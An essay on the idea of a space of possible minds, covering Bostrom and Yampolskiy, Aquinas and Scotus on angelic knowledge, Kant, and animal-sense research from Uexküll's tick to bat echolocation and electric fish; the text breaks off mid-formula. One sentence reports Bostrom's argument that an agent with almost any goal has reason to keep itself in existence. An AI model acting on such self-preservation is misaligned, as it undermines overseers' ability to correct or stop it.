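# The idea of a space of possible minds, from medieval angels to early writing on AI risk

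## What it means to speak of a space of possible minds

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist. People picture it as a territory in which each point is one kind of mind. Some points are human minds, others are the minds of bats and octopuses, and many are minds that have never existed. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman gave the idea its usual name in a 1984 book chapter. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes the biological minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial intelligence, kinds of intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and all artificial intelligence that could be built. Writers on AI risk tend to say "mind design space" instead, which an entry of that name on the discussion forum LessWrong defines as the configuration space of possible minds.

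The idea of a space of possible minds serves mainly to correct the habit of judging how different two minds are by comparing them with other minds we know, nearly all of which are human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) compares the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the television comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different. Bostrom argues that if their brains were laid side by side, an observer might not be able to tell whose was whose, and that the layers of the cortex and the types of neuron would also match under a microscope. Human minds therefore form a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the wider space. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that a difference too small to see can have profound effects on how a brain works, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

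The idea of a space of possible minds is older than the phrase. Medieval theologians worked out in detail how an angel, a mind without a body, would come to know things. The idea is still current. A talk synopsis from AISB (2026), a British society for the study of AI, proposes to map the properties of minds without giving priority to the human one, in the hope of better understanding animal rights, communication with aliens and the nature of consciousness.

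### Points, dimensions and distance

A space, in this sense, is a collection of points with some relations between them. Each dimension, or axis, is one way the points can differ. A region is a group of points that lie together, and distance measures how far apart two points are. Biologists routinely use such spaces to compare bodies. They measure a set of skulls or wings, place each animal according to its measurements, and treat the distance between two positions as a difference in form, as *Dynamic Morphospaces for Animal Locomotion* explains.

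Nobody has comparable measurements for minds, so this toy example uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for a bee, a dog, a person and a chess program on four traits.

| | Plans ahead | Follows formal rules | Range of senses | Attachment to companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Person | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Chess program | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The distances between the same four minds depend on which traits are chosen as the map's axes. If the axes are planning and formal rules, the person and the chess program differ by 3 on one axis and 2 on the other, which by Pythagoras's theorem puts them 3.6 units apart. The dog is 7.2 units from the person, and the chess program is the person's nearest neighbour. If the axes are senses and attachment, the dog is 1 unit from the person, the bee is 6, and the chess program is almost 11.

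Even once the axes are chosen, which minds count as close can depend on how each axis is scaled. With planning and attachment as the axes, the dog is 4 units from the person and the chess program is 9.5, so the dog is nearer. But if planning seems to deserve finer grading and is marked out of 50 instead of 10, the dog is 20 units away and the chess program 17.5, so the chess program is nearer. Length and width avoid this problem because both can be measured in centimetres. Planning and attachment have no common unit, so it is hard to see what would make one scaling the right one.

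Some traits cannot be scored. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy 2014) quotes Ivan Havel at length. Havel imagined an "intelligence space" with an axis for every conceivable ability. Some of these axes have a measured scale, others only rank minds as stronger or weaker, and others record a yes or no. On a ranked axis, we can say that a dog plans further ahead than a bee, but not how much further.

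*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) accepts this limit. One of its maps places bacteria, slime moulds, laboratory-grown organoids and a nematode worm along three axes: spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The paper states that the space "is not metric", meaning that the systems have positions relative to one another but the distances between them have no numerical value. The map can still show clusters and large empty regions. A second map puts most artificial systems at high computational complexity and low agency, with a wide gap between them and living things. Much of that gap comes from the paper's definition of agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so as to keep itself in existence. A program that its owner can copy, pause and restart has little need to do this, so it scores low however capable it is. An axis for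 how independently a system pursues a goal might well put some of the same programs elsewhere.

The axes of a space of minds might be derived from data. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in 78 pairs. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a five-year-old girl, a dead woman, a sociable robot named Kismet, and God. Each survey covered one question, such as which of the two characters was more able to feel pain, and 18 of the questions concerned mental capacities. The researchers extracted two dimensions from 2,399 completed surveys using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables behind many correlated ratings. Experience, which included hunger, fear and pain, accounted for 88% of the variance, and Agency, which included planning, self-control and memory, accounted for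 8%. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

This two-axis map has real numbers, but they measure opinions, so Kismet's position shows what the respondents believed about Kismet. Researchers also disagree about how many axes are needed to describe those opinions. The abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Probing How Americans Think About Mental Life* (2017) calls the two-part reading premature, because it may capture how people tell different beings apart but miss how they divide up mental life itself. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites studies that describe mind with one, two and three dimensions. In *The Book of Minds*, the science writer Philip Ball suggests intelligence, experience, memory and purpose as possible axes for minds themselves, but grants that nobody yet knows what the coordinates are.

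*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* points out that two biological forms close together on a map may be separated by many changes in how an embryo develops. Closeness on a map of minds likewise need not mean that evolution or an engineer could easily get from one mind to the other.

### What counts as a mind

A space of possible minds also needs a boundary, and writers draw it in very different places. Solé and colleagues draw it broadly. They define cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act upon information, and they treat it as a matter of degree, so even single cells qualify. They also describe the opposing view, on which cognition begins only past some threshold, such as having a nervous system, handling symbols or having intentional states. Defenders of a threshold worry that without one, any system that organises itself or responds to its surroundings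 will count as cognitive, making the term too broad to be useful.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, concedes that no universal definition of mind exists and settles on "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment", which excludes rocks. He then equates minds with programs that would behave intelligently if run. Since any program is a string of binary digits, every mind corresponds to a whole number. One odd consequence of the definition is that a copy of a mind counts as a new mind if only its favourite number is changed from N to N+1, which makes the set of minds infinite almost by stipulation. There is also no general procedure for picking the minds out of the list of programs, because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules one out for any non-trivial property of what programs do. Yampolskiy gets around this by putting an arbitrary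 time limit on the check.

On a strict definition, only a being with experiences has a mind. *All manner of mind*, Francescotti's (2023) review of Ball's book, reports this as Ball's working definition: there must be something it is like to be the entity. Francescotti doubts that this definition fits the rest of the book. Memory, imagination, planning and intelligence are all mental, and arguably each could occur without any felt quality, especially since some human mental processes are unconscious. Elsewhere in the book, Ball gives an intermediate definition, that a mind "seeks what is meaningful to it in the universe". Shanahan's space of possible minds may include regions without consciousness, and Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed across it. Shanahan suggests that an AI might be aware of its surroundings yet feel no emotion and be incapable of suffering.

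The strict definition excludes the chess program in the toy example, unless it has experiences that nobody suspects, while the generous one includes a slime mould. The strict definition also makes the size of the space depend on an unsettled dispute between people who hold that consciousness is a form of computation and people who hold that only living systems can have it (Lawrence, 2026, *What Counts As A Mind?*). If the second group is right, the strict definition excludes every ordinary computer program.

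Writers use the term "digital minds" in different senses. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) instead defines them by a cluster of traits. A system with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy counts, and so does an unintelligent one that has a coherent personality and learns from interacting with the world.

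### Four claims that travel together

Writers who use the picture often run four claims into one:

1. Minds vary widely.
2. Human minds fill only a tiny part of the range.
3. Some minds are beyond human understanding.
4. No generalisation is safe across all minds.

Yampolskiy asserts the first three claims within a few pages. He also borrows a map from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew the fourth claim from it. The claims are separate and need different support.

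The claim that minds vary widely is the easiest to establish. It takes only a few examples that everyone accepts as minds, such as a dog and a person, and some respect in which they differ. It doesn't require measuring the whole space and barely requires a definition of a mind, although a strict definition will narrow the range.

The claim that human minds fill a tiny part of the range requires the range to have a boundary, since otherwise there is no whole for them to be a part of. It also requires a measure, a rule that gives each region a weight. Yampolskiy's infinite list is no substitute, because varying the favourite number of a human mind also yields infinitely many minds that are human in every other way. Bostrom's comparison of Arendt and Hill supports the more modest claim that human minds are close together compared with how far apart minds could be, though even that depends on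 the choice of axes.

Whether some minds are beyond human understanding depends more on what "understand" means than on what "mind" means. Yampolskiy gives a short proof that some are. A human mind has a finite number of possible states and some minds have far more, so by the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some must share) no human mind can fully understand them. This rules out a complete copy, state for state, inside a human head. But a physicist understands a jar of gas without having a separate thought for every arrangement of its molecules. Yampolskiy's paper also contains a looser test, under which one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. By that test, a human could understand the function of a mind with an enormous number of states if its output were predictable enough.

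Taken literally, the claim that no generalisation about minds is safe is false once "mind" is defined. If every mind must by definition have experiences, then "all minds have experiences" is a safe generalisation. The claim is worth debating only for traits that the definition leaves open, and the variety of possible minds is not enough to settle it. Triangles vary without limit, yet the angles of every triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. Bostrom, who believes that human minds form a tight cluster, argues in the same paper for a generalisation that extends far beyond them. He argues that an agent with almost any goal about the future has a reason to stay in existence, because it can then help to achieve that goal. This generalisation allows for exceptions but covers a very wide range of minds.

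The risk lies in generalising from humans to other minds. According to LessWrong's entry, one can safely assume that a human stranger feels emotions such as anger and sadness, has the usual senses and speaks a language. These traits came from evolutionary pressures on human ancestors, and a mind with a different history need not have any of them.

### Eight kinds of evidence

Nobody has met most of the minds in question, so writers have had to reason about them indirectly, in roughly eight ways, including these four. Medieval theologians argued from doctrine, which can show at most that the idea of a mind without a body is coherent if one accepts the premises. Observing animals can establish that real creatures sense and act in worlds unlike the human one, but only for life on Earth. Reflecting on experience, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel did when he asked what it is like to be a bat, can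 show at most that some facts about another mind are out of reach for anyone who does not share its point of view. Arguments from human limits can make it plausible that people cannot think some thoughts, but can never give an example of one.

Evolutionary models start from the geneticist Sewall Wright's space of all possible gene combinations and can show how little of it natural selection has filled. They cannot show that the missing combinations would have worked, since Wright, as *Network morphospace* recounts, held that most of them have zero fitness. Analysis of designs, the method of the 1980s AI researchers, can show what a given arrangement of parts would make possible and which arrangements conflict. Experiments and comparisons can test whether minds that formed separately came out alike, but only in the few available cases. Fiction can show at most that an author and a reader can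 imagine a mind, and authors often give it human traits without noticing. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on the pulp magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive.

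## Arguments from doctrine: how medieval theologians described angelic minds

The *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook that the Italian friar Thomas Aquinas wrote between about 1265 and 1273, contains one of the most detailed descriptions of a non-human mind. Fifteen consecutive questions, as Aquinas called his chapters, are about angels, and five of those are about how angels know things. Philosophers of the time also called these bodiless minds "separate substances", meaning substances separate from matter. Aquinas could not observe angels, so he took premises from Scripture, earlier Christian writers and Aristotle, and worked out what such a mind would have to be like.

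### Why there should be minds without bodies

In *The Substance of Angels Considered Absolutely*, Aquinas argues that a perfect universe must include angels. He reasons that God creates by understanding and willing, and that an effect resembles its cause most fully when it shares the feature through which the cause works, as when a hot thing heats another. A universe that resembles God as fully as it can will therefore contain creatures that understand. Aquinas holds that understanding cannot be the act of a body, because a body exists only at a particular place and time, while a person who understands what a triangle is grasps something true of triangles everywhere. He concludes that some creatures must be bodiless.

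Humans look like a counterexample, since they understand and have bodies. Aquinas held that the human intellect is immaterial, although it depends on the senses to supply what it thinks about. In the next question he adds the premise that where there is an imperfect member of a kind there must also be a perfect one, so intellects that need a body imply intellects that do not. Few people would now accept this premise. For example, the fact that every circle ever drawn is slightly off is no reason to expect that a perfect one has been drawn somewhere.

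One objection to the claim that no physical body can understand is that physical things can apparently represent something general. The printed word "triangle" is a patch of ink in one place, yet it stands for triangles in general. Aquinas could answer that the ink stands for triangles only because minds read it that way. Philosophers still disagree about whether matter could mean anything without such a reader.

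Aquinas also knew an older argument from Aristotle, that the heavenly spheres turn forever and each of their movements needs an immaterial mover. Aristotle counted 55 movements, or 47 on another reckoning. Bazán (2010), in *On angels and human beings*, argues that only proofs of this type meet Aquinas's own standards for philosophy, and that they fail because their astronomy is obsolete. Bazán concludes that philosophers should drop the notion of separate substances. Alfred Freddoso, who translated the *Summa*, observes in the course notes *Summa Theologiae 1, qq. 50-64* that the *Summa*'s main argument for angels does not use the heavenly movers. That argument therefore does not depend on the old astronomy, but it does depend on a premise about what God intended. Bazán reports that Aquinas thought philosophers had demonstrated nothing about the nature of angels and had said little that was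 even probable. For readers who doubt the premises, the rest of the account is conditional, describing how a mind with no body would know things if one existed.

### How a mind without senses would know things

Aquinas, like Aristotle, held that human knowledge starts with the senses. In Freddoso's example, a person sees a dog called Fido, and the intellect sets aside what is particular to Fido at that place and time and keeps what makes Fido a dog. This leaves a form in the intellect, a likeness through which the person can think about dogs.

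In *Of The Knowledge Of The Angels*, Aquinas argues that angels have only intellect and will, because sight needs eyes, hearing needs ears, and angels have no bodies. They have no imagination, and they have memory only in the sense that an intellect can retain what it knows. They also lack the "active intellect", the human power of extracting forms from sense experience, because they have no sense experience.

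In *Of The Medium Of The Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas considers whether an angel might know everything simply by knowing itself. He answers that only God can, because God is the source of everything, while an angel is only one limited thing among others. An angel therefore needs forms to know other things, and since it has no senses with which to draw them from objects, God must supply them when he creates it. Aquinas supports this with an analogy. Heavenly bodies are complete from the start, while earthly matter takes on one form after another, and in the same way angelic intellects have their forms from the start, while human intellects acquire them over time. The analogy no longer works, because stars change too, but the argument from the angel's lack of senses does not depend on it.

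In *Of The Angel's Knowledge Of Immaterial Things*, Aquinas raises an objection to the idea that angels' minds are given their forms in advance. If God now created one more angel, the existing angels would have no form for it and could not know it. Aquinas replies that God fitted the forms to the universe he had decided to make, just as a builder who planned a larger house would have laid larger foundations. This answers the objection only because God both supplies the forms and makes the world, and never changes his plan.

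It is also hard to see how an angel could know individual things through general forms. Some thinkers had said that angels know individuals only through general causes, like an astronomer who calculates that an eclipse is coming. Aquinas objects in *Of The Angel's Knowledge Of Material Things* that the astronomer does not know the eclipse is happening now without looking, and that an angel who guards a particular person must know that person. His solution is that God causes the whole of each thing, including its matter, so forms copied from God's ideas represent individuals as well as kinds. This solution depends on theology, because without a creator whose ideas already cover every individual, nothing would make an angel's form of a dog represent any particular dog.

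Aquinas holds that higher angels know more through fewer forms. He compares them to quick students, who can grasp many things from a few, while slower ones need every detail explained. He considers the objection that general knowledge is vaguer, since knowing only that a creature is an animal is knowing less than that it is a human being. He answers that a mind can know each particular thing fully *through* one general form. Human prudence, for instance, is one virtue that covers what appears as boldness in the lion and wariness in the fox. In *De veritate* he explains that human concepts cannot do this because they come from things and do not surpass them, so one human concept cannot represent many things in their individual detail.

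### One theorem, known in two ways

Aquinas's rules are easier to see in an example, though this one is not his. To prove that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees, a person can draw a triangle with corners A, B and C, and then a line through C parallel to the side AB. The triangle's angle at C now has another angle on each side of it. By a rule about parallel lines, these two outer angles equal the angles at A and B. The three angles at C together make a straight line, which is 180 degrees, so the angles of the triangle also add up to 180 degrees.

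To prove that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, a person has to think of drawing an extra line, recall a rule about angles, and move from one known truth to another. Aquinas calls such thinking discursive, and in *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge* he denies that angels do it. An angel that grasped what a triangle is would grasp in the same act everything that follows from that, including the sum of its angles. It would not even join the subject "triangle" to a predicate about angles. It could follow the human proof and see that it was valid, but would learn nothing from it. Aquinas therefore reserves the word "rational" for humans and calls angels "intellectual". On his account, people need reasoning because their intellectual light is weak.

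A low-ranking angel might have separate forms for the triangle, the square and the pentagon, while a higher one had a single form for all straight-sided figures. The formula (n − 2) × 180, which gives the sum of the angles in degrees for a figure with n sides, is a faint human equivalent. But a person must still calculate the sum for each figure, and the formula gives no other properties, whereas the higher angel's form would contain every property of each figure. Aquinas also holds that an angel can think at once of everything that falls under one form, but not of things that fall under different forms. The lower angel would therefore consider the triangle and then the square, so its thoughts would follow one another in time even though it never reasoned.

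All this assumes that the truths about a thing lie within its nature, where a strong enough intellect can see them. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. An intellect that saw all the consequences of its principles at once could do what no program can. Aquinas's angel therefore falls outside Yampolskiy's space of minds, which consists entirely of programs.

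### What angels cannot know

Aquinas held that angels have limited knowledge of the future. They know for certain the events that follow necessarily from their causes, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Where causes usually but not always produce an effect, angels conjecture, as a doctor does about a patient's recovery, though much more accurately. They do not know chance events in advance. Only God knows future events in themselves, because all of time is present to God at once. One objection was that the forms through which an angel knows things apply equally to past, present and future. Aquinas replied that a thing that does not yet exist has no nature for the forms to resemble.

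Angels also cannot read secret thoughts. They can infer a good deal from the body, since doctors can detect some emotions from the pulse and angels perceive much subtler changes. One angel can see which forms another has, but not which of them the other is using at that moment, because that depends on the will, and only God has access to the will. An angel could therefore know every theorem in geometry without knowing which one a geometer was thinking about.

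Aquinas bases both limits, on knowing chance events and on knowing thoughts, on biblical verses that reserve such knowledge for God, and then looks for reasons behind them. His argument about chance does not need the verse if some events really are matters of chance, because even perfect knowledge of the causes would not reveal what the causes leave open. The limit on thoughts depends on his view that no created power can look into the will, which someone who takes choices to be events in the brain has no reason to accept.

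Fallen angels, or demons, can also be wrong in one way. They never mistake the natural properties of anything, but a demon that sees a dead man may conclude that he will not rise again, because it judges by nature alone and leaves out what God may do.

### Every angel a kind of its own

Aquinas held that two things of the same kind share a form and differ in their matter. There are many whitenesses only because there are many white things, and a whiteness that existed apart from any object would be the only one. Angels have no matter, so no two can be of the same kind, and each differs from every other as a horse differs from a dog.

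Aquinas also holds that angels vastly outnumber material things. Aristotle had tied the number of separate substances to the number of heavenly movements, and the Jewish philosopher Maimonides had reconciled that small number with Scripture by taking many biblical "angels" to be human messengers or natural powers. Aquinas argues instead that God makes more of what is more perfect. The incorruptible heavens are far larger than the earth, and since bodiless things have no size, they must exceed material things in number. Bazán objects to an earlier step, where Aquinas says that nothing rules out angels with no sphere to move, because this shows only that such angels are possible and Aquinas treats them as actual.

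Together, these conclusions give an early version of the claim that human minds fill only a tiny part of the range of minds. All humans belong to one kind, while angels make up an immense number of kinds. Counting kinds gives a way to measure the human share, which Yampolskiy's infinite list lacks. But the count comes from a principle about what God prefers to make, and there is no other evidence for or against it.

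Aquinas compares kinds to numbers, which differ by the addition or subtraction of a unit, and holds that even within one order of angels some are first, some in the middle and some last. Human intellects rank lowest. His space of minds is therefore a ladder, on which higher minds grasp more through fewer forms. It has no place for two minds that differ without either being higher. He also warns that people cannot apprehend angels as they are in themselves, a limit of the kind that philosophers now call cognitive closure.

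### Duns Scotus and the condemnation of 1277

On 7 March 1277, three years to the day after Aquinas's death, the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned 219 propositions that he believed people were teaching at the university. One was that God could not make several intelligences of the same species, because they have no matter. This matched Aquinas's view, but historians disagree about whether Tempier was targeting him or teachers in the arts faculty who followed Aristotle more closely. In 1325, two years after the pope made Aquinas a saint, a later bishop withdrew the condemnation where it affected Aquinas's teaching.

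Tempier's concern was God's power. Aquinas agreed that God can do anything that involves no contradiction, but thought that two angels of one kind would involve one. The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (about 1266 to 1308) argued that there was no contradiction. If God annihilated an angel, its kind would still be possible, and God could create a different angel of that kind. Scotus also pointed to human souls, which are many, belong to one kind, and survive without their bodies after death. Aquinas had explained this by saying that each soul keeps the individuality it had from its own body. Scotus thought that every individual thing, material or immaterial, has a distinct feature that makes it this one and no other, later known as "haecceity" or thisness. In terms of the space of minds, they disagreed over whether several minds can occupy the same point without differing in matter.

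Scotus also held that angels can learn from things. Aquinas had rejected this idea because he thought that an object can become a concept only through an image in the imagination, which angels lack, and that angels don't need new forms. Scotus considered the power to draw concepts from things a strength, and thought a higher mind should not lack a strength that a lower one has. He added that an inborn form represents its object in the same way whether or not the object currently exists, so an angel needs some direct contact with a thing to know that it is there now. He called this contact intuitive cognition.

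Aquinas could reply that when Fido is born, he comes to match a form the angel already has, and the angel thereby knows him. But it is hard to see how this match could amount to knowledge if nothing in the angel changes. An accurate photograph of a house looks the same after the house burns down, so no one could learn of the fire by studying it. Scotus seems to have the better argument, and he draws mostly on general points about representation and very little on doctrine about angels.

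### The angel as a thought experiment

In *Thought Experiments* (2008), the historian of philosophy Dominik Perler argues that late medieval writers used angels to study cognition under ideal conditions, without the complications of having a body. The work of the English Franciscan William of Ockham fits this reading well. When he lectured on whether a higher angel needs fewer forms than a lower one, he said he was extending the question to the human intellect. He defined a form as something that comes before an act of thinking and can remain when the object has gone, and argued that neither angels nor humans need any such thing.

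One reason to resist Perler's reading is that people who invent thought experiments usually know the case is imaginary, whereas medieval theologians believed in angels. Bazán writes that separate substances were "an undisputed part of the world" in which Aquinas lived. Much of what Aquinas wrote about angels, such as how they guard people and learn of the Incarnation, makes little sense as an idealised model of knowing. Perler's reading is most convincing as a claim about how particular arguments worked, whatever the theologians believed. An argument about whether inborn forms could reveal what exists now does not require angels to exist, so Bazán's case against the proofs that angels exist does not affect it.

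Later philosophers still argued for superior minds, but for different reasons. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), thought it probable that there are more kinds of intelligent creature above humans than kinds of material thing below them. He saw no gaps in the visible world, where flying fish are close to birds and seals live both on land and at sea. Since humans are much further from God than from the lowest creature, he expected many more steps above them than below. Locke admitted that people know almost nothing of these spirits, and compared humans to a worm shut in one drawer of a cabinet, with no idea of the senses or understanding of a man. His animal examples come from observation, but his argument for the steps above humans still depends on a God who leaves no gaps. The living world does have gaps, because so many intermediate forms have died out.

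In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant contrasted human understanding with a hypothetical "intuitive" understanding, without appealing to spirits. Human understanding applies general concepts to whatever the senses supply, while an intuitive understanding would grasp a whole and see every part as determined by it. This is closer to Aquinas's God than to his angels, who must be given the forms through which they know things. Kant said he did not have to prove that such an understanding is possible, only that the idea contains no contradiction, because he wanted to show that the human way of explaining things is one among others. He used the contrast to suggest that people see organisms as if someone had designed them because of how human understanding works, whatever the organisms themselves are like.

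A reader who rejects Aquinas's premises can adopt Kant's standard. This means dropping Aquinas's claims about the number of angels, their ranks and their freedom from natural error, which depend on God's intentions, but keeping his conditional ones. If a mind received no information from the world, its knowledge would have to be built in and would be only as good as its fit with the world, which the mind could not check for itself. Sensing, learning and reasoning in steps are also separate features, which a mind might have in combinations other than the human one. Aquinas's observation that people grasp some things without reasoning does not depend on theology. Most adults see at a glance that there are three cups on a table but have to count seventeen, and it is easy to conceive of a mind that sees seventeen just as directly.

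## Evidence from animals: sensory worlds that humans do not share

Aquinas had no way to check his account of minds without human senses, but biologists can watch and experiment on animals that sense the world differently from people. The Estonian-born German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) built an influential theory from such research. According to EGO, an online history of Europe, his 1909 book *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* ("Environment and Inner World of Animals") introduced the term "Umwelt" and distinguished it from an organism's surroundings.

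An animal's Umwelt is the part of its surroundings that it senses and acts on. Its surroundings are everything around it that an observer could describe. Uexküll asks readers of his popular 1934 book *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (English translation by Joseph O'Neil, 2010) to picture each insect in a flowering meadow inside a bubble that holds everything it can sense. He adds that what people call the surroundings are really the human Umwelt, so people live in bubbles too.

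### The tick, cue by cue

Uexküll thought that sensing and acting form a loop, which he called the functional cycle. An animal senses a feature of an object, which sets off an action. The action changes the object, or the animal's position on it, which removes the first cue and often supplies a new one that sets off the next action.

His main example is a female tick that has mated and needs blood to produce eggs. She has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, and this guides her up to the tip of a branch. Three cycles then follow:

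1. The skin glands of mammals give off butyric acid. When the tick smells it, she lets go of the branch.
2. If she lands on an animal's hair, the touch of the hair replaces the smell as her cue, and she runs about.
3. When she reaches a bare patch of skin, its warmth replaces the touch, and she bores in and drinks.

If a female tick lands on something cold, she climbs back up. In experiments, ticks drank any liquid offered through an artificial membrane as long as it was at the right temperature, and Uexküll inferred that they have no sense of taste. After one meal the tick drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

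Uexküll stressed that only three of the hundreds of signals a mammal gives off affect the tick. That count is a little low even by his own description, since the tick also uses light to climb. Later biologists found that ticks detect carbon dioxide as well, and that they mostly grab a passing animal with their front legs instead of dropping onto it. These corrections don't change his main point that the tick responds to very little of what a human observer would notice.

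Uexküll was careful about how far this evidence goes. In the chapter on the spaces in which animals live, he writes that he does not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick, only whether it affects what the tick does. He was less careful about time. The Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive for 18 years without food. Uexküll argued that no animal could endure an unchanging world for so long, so the waiting tick must be in a sleeplike state in which time stands still for it. He then concluded that there can be no time without a living subject. But the Rostock ticks showed only that a tick can survive 18 years unfed. Those years still passed for the institute's staff, and a dormant body that uses very little energy would explain the ticks' survival.

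### How long a moment lasts

Uexküll believed that each animal experiences time in "moments", the shortest stretches within which it notices no change. He put the human moment at one eighteenth of a second. He wrote that people hear 18 vibrations of the air per second as a single note and feel 18 taps per second on the skin as steady pressure.

His evidence that the moment varies between animals came from other people's experiments, including one on a snail that he credits to an unnamed "young German researcher". The researcher clamped the snail's shell in place above a rubber ball floating on water. The snail could crawl without moving forward, because the ball slid away beneath it. If the researcher held a small stick at its foot, the snail climbed onto it. If the stick tapped the snail one to three times a second, the snail turned away, but at four or more taps a second it began to climb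 onto the stick again.

Uexküll concluded that the snail's moment lasts between a third and a quarter of a second, and that a stick tapping four times a second is at rest in the snail's world. He also inferred that everything seems to move much faster to a snail than to a person, and that the snail's own crawling does not seem slow to it. But the experiment shows only that the snail reacts to rapid taps as it does to a still stick. The touch receptors in its foot might blur the taps together while its other senses, or the rest of its nervous system, run at some other speed.

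Researchers now measure something similar with flickering lights. The critical flicker fusion frequency is the highest rate at which an animal can still tell a flickering light from a steady one. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) gives 60 flashes a second as the human average, and rates of 129 for blue tits and 137 for pied flycatchers. These figures support Uexküll's idea that animals divide time differently. They count against his claim that all the human senses share one moment of an eighteenth of a second, because a light flashing 18 times a second visibly flickers. Film at that rate does look like continuous movement, but the limits for seeing continuous movement and seeing a steady light are different.

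### Uexküll's belief in a plan

Uexküll opposed biologists who regarded animals as machines. He argued that a metal bell clapper responds to heat, acid and electricity as any other metal would, while a muscle responds to all of them by contracting. He concluded that every living cell is a "machine operator" that perceives and acts. But a mousetrap also snaps shut whatever sets it off, and nobody thinks it perceives the mouse. New World Encyclopedia's *Jakob von Uexküll* places him close to the vitalism of Hans Driesch, a biologist who held that physics and chemistry alone could not account for living things.

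He also thought that natural selection could not explain how well animals fit their worlds. He held that they fit "according to plan", the simplest as perfectly as the most complex. One of his examples was a beetle larva that bores a tunnel through a pea while the pea is still soft. The adult beetle will need the tunnel to get out once the pea has hardened, but the larva cannot know this. But selection can explain the tunnel without foresight, since larvae that failed to bore one died inside the pea and left no descendants.

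One of Uexküll's own experiments counts against a perfect fit. He covered a pea in glue and swung it on a thread in front of a sunny window. Flies dived at the pea and stuck to it, and all those he caught were male. They had evidently responded to the pea as they would to a female in flight. Selection favours whatever works often enough, so one would expect it to produce mating cues that are usually reliable but that a pea can imitate.

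Uexküll's opposition to the machine view gave him a reason to ask what matters to the animal, at a time when behaviourists dismissed such questions. It also led him away from Aquinas's ladder of minds. If a tick's world suits a tick, it makes little sense to call it a defective version of the human world. Biologists can accept this without accepting his idea of conformity to plan, which also had unpleasant associations. Uexküll signed a professors' declaration of support for Hitler in 1933, and *Uexküll's Surroundings* (Schnödl and Sprenger, 2021) has a chapter on that idea and his relationship with Nazism.

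### Senses that humans lack

Uexküll often relied on his own interpretation of animal behavior. Other biologists established non-human senses more firmly by removing or matching every cue except the one they were studying, then checking whether the animal could still do its task.

In the early 1910s, the German eye specialist Carl von Hess maintained that bees are colour-blind. Karl von Frisch, an Austrian zoologist, tested this by feeding bees sugar water on a blue card that lay among grey cards of many shades. He moved the blue card around so that the bees could not learn its position. Then he laid out clean cards with empty dishes, and the bees still gathered on the blue one. If bees saw only differences in brightness, one of the greys would have looked the same as the blue, and they would have visited that card too. Covering the cards with glass made no difference, which ruled out smell.

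Bees that von Frisch trained on red cards confused red with black and dark grey. Later experimenters showed that bees also see ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, and many flowers have ultraviolet markings around their nectar. The bee's range of colours therefore overlaps with the human range, but neither contains the other.

Echolocation took much longer to discover. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could fly without hitting things, and he and the Swiss surgeon Louis Jurine found that bats with blocked ears could not. Nobody could explain this, because bats seemed to fly in silence. In 1938 Donald Griffin, then a student at Harvard, and the physicist George Pierce used Pierce's ultrasound detector to show that bats produce sounds too high for people to hear.

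Griffin and Robert Galambos then hung a row of wires across a room, about 30 centimetres apart, and counted how often bats hit them. Bats with covered eyes avoided the wires about as well as before. Bats with plugged ears and bats with their mouths tied shut hit them about as often as they would by chance. Bats that only listened for sounds in the room would not have needed their mouths, so Griffin and Galambos concluded that bats steer by the echoes of their own cries. Nagel chose the bat for his argument about experience because of this sense.

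Electric fish have a sense that humans lack entirely. *Gymnarchus niloticus*, an African river fish, produces weak electric pulses of a few volts from its tail. The Cambridge zoologist Hans Lissmann noticed that it avoided obstacles even when swimming backwards. Time's *Two-Way Fish* reports that the fish fled when he dipped the ends of a copper wire into the tank. Lissmann suspected that the fish found objects by sensing how they distorted its own electric field.

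The copper wire was poor evidence. Lissmann and Machin (1958), in *The Mechanism of Object Location in Gymnarchus niloticus and Similar Fish*, explain that impurities on the surface of metal in water generate small currents, which the fish might have felt. It was sensitive enough to do so, since it reacted when they swept a magnet past the outside of its tank, half a metre away, which induced only about 0.03 millionths of a volt per centimetre in the water. They decided to rely only on experiments with no metal in the water.

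They also considered two rival explanations. The fish might feel changes in water pressure near an object, or tiny voltages that arise as water moves through the Earth's magnetic field. Both depend on an object's shape and neither depends on how well it conducts electricity. The electrical explanation predicts that a fish can tell apart two objects of the same shape that conduct differently. It also predicts that the fish will confuse two objects that distort its field in the same way. For a long cylinder, Lissmann and Machin calculated the size of the distortion from a quantity that they named "imprimence":

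imprimence = a² × (σ₀ − σ) / (σ₀ + σ)

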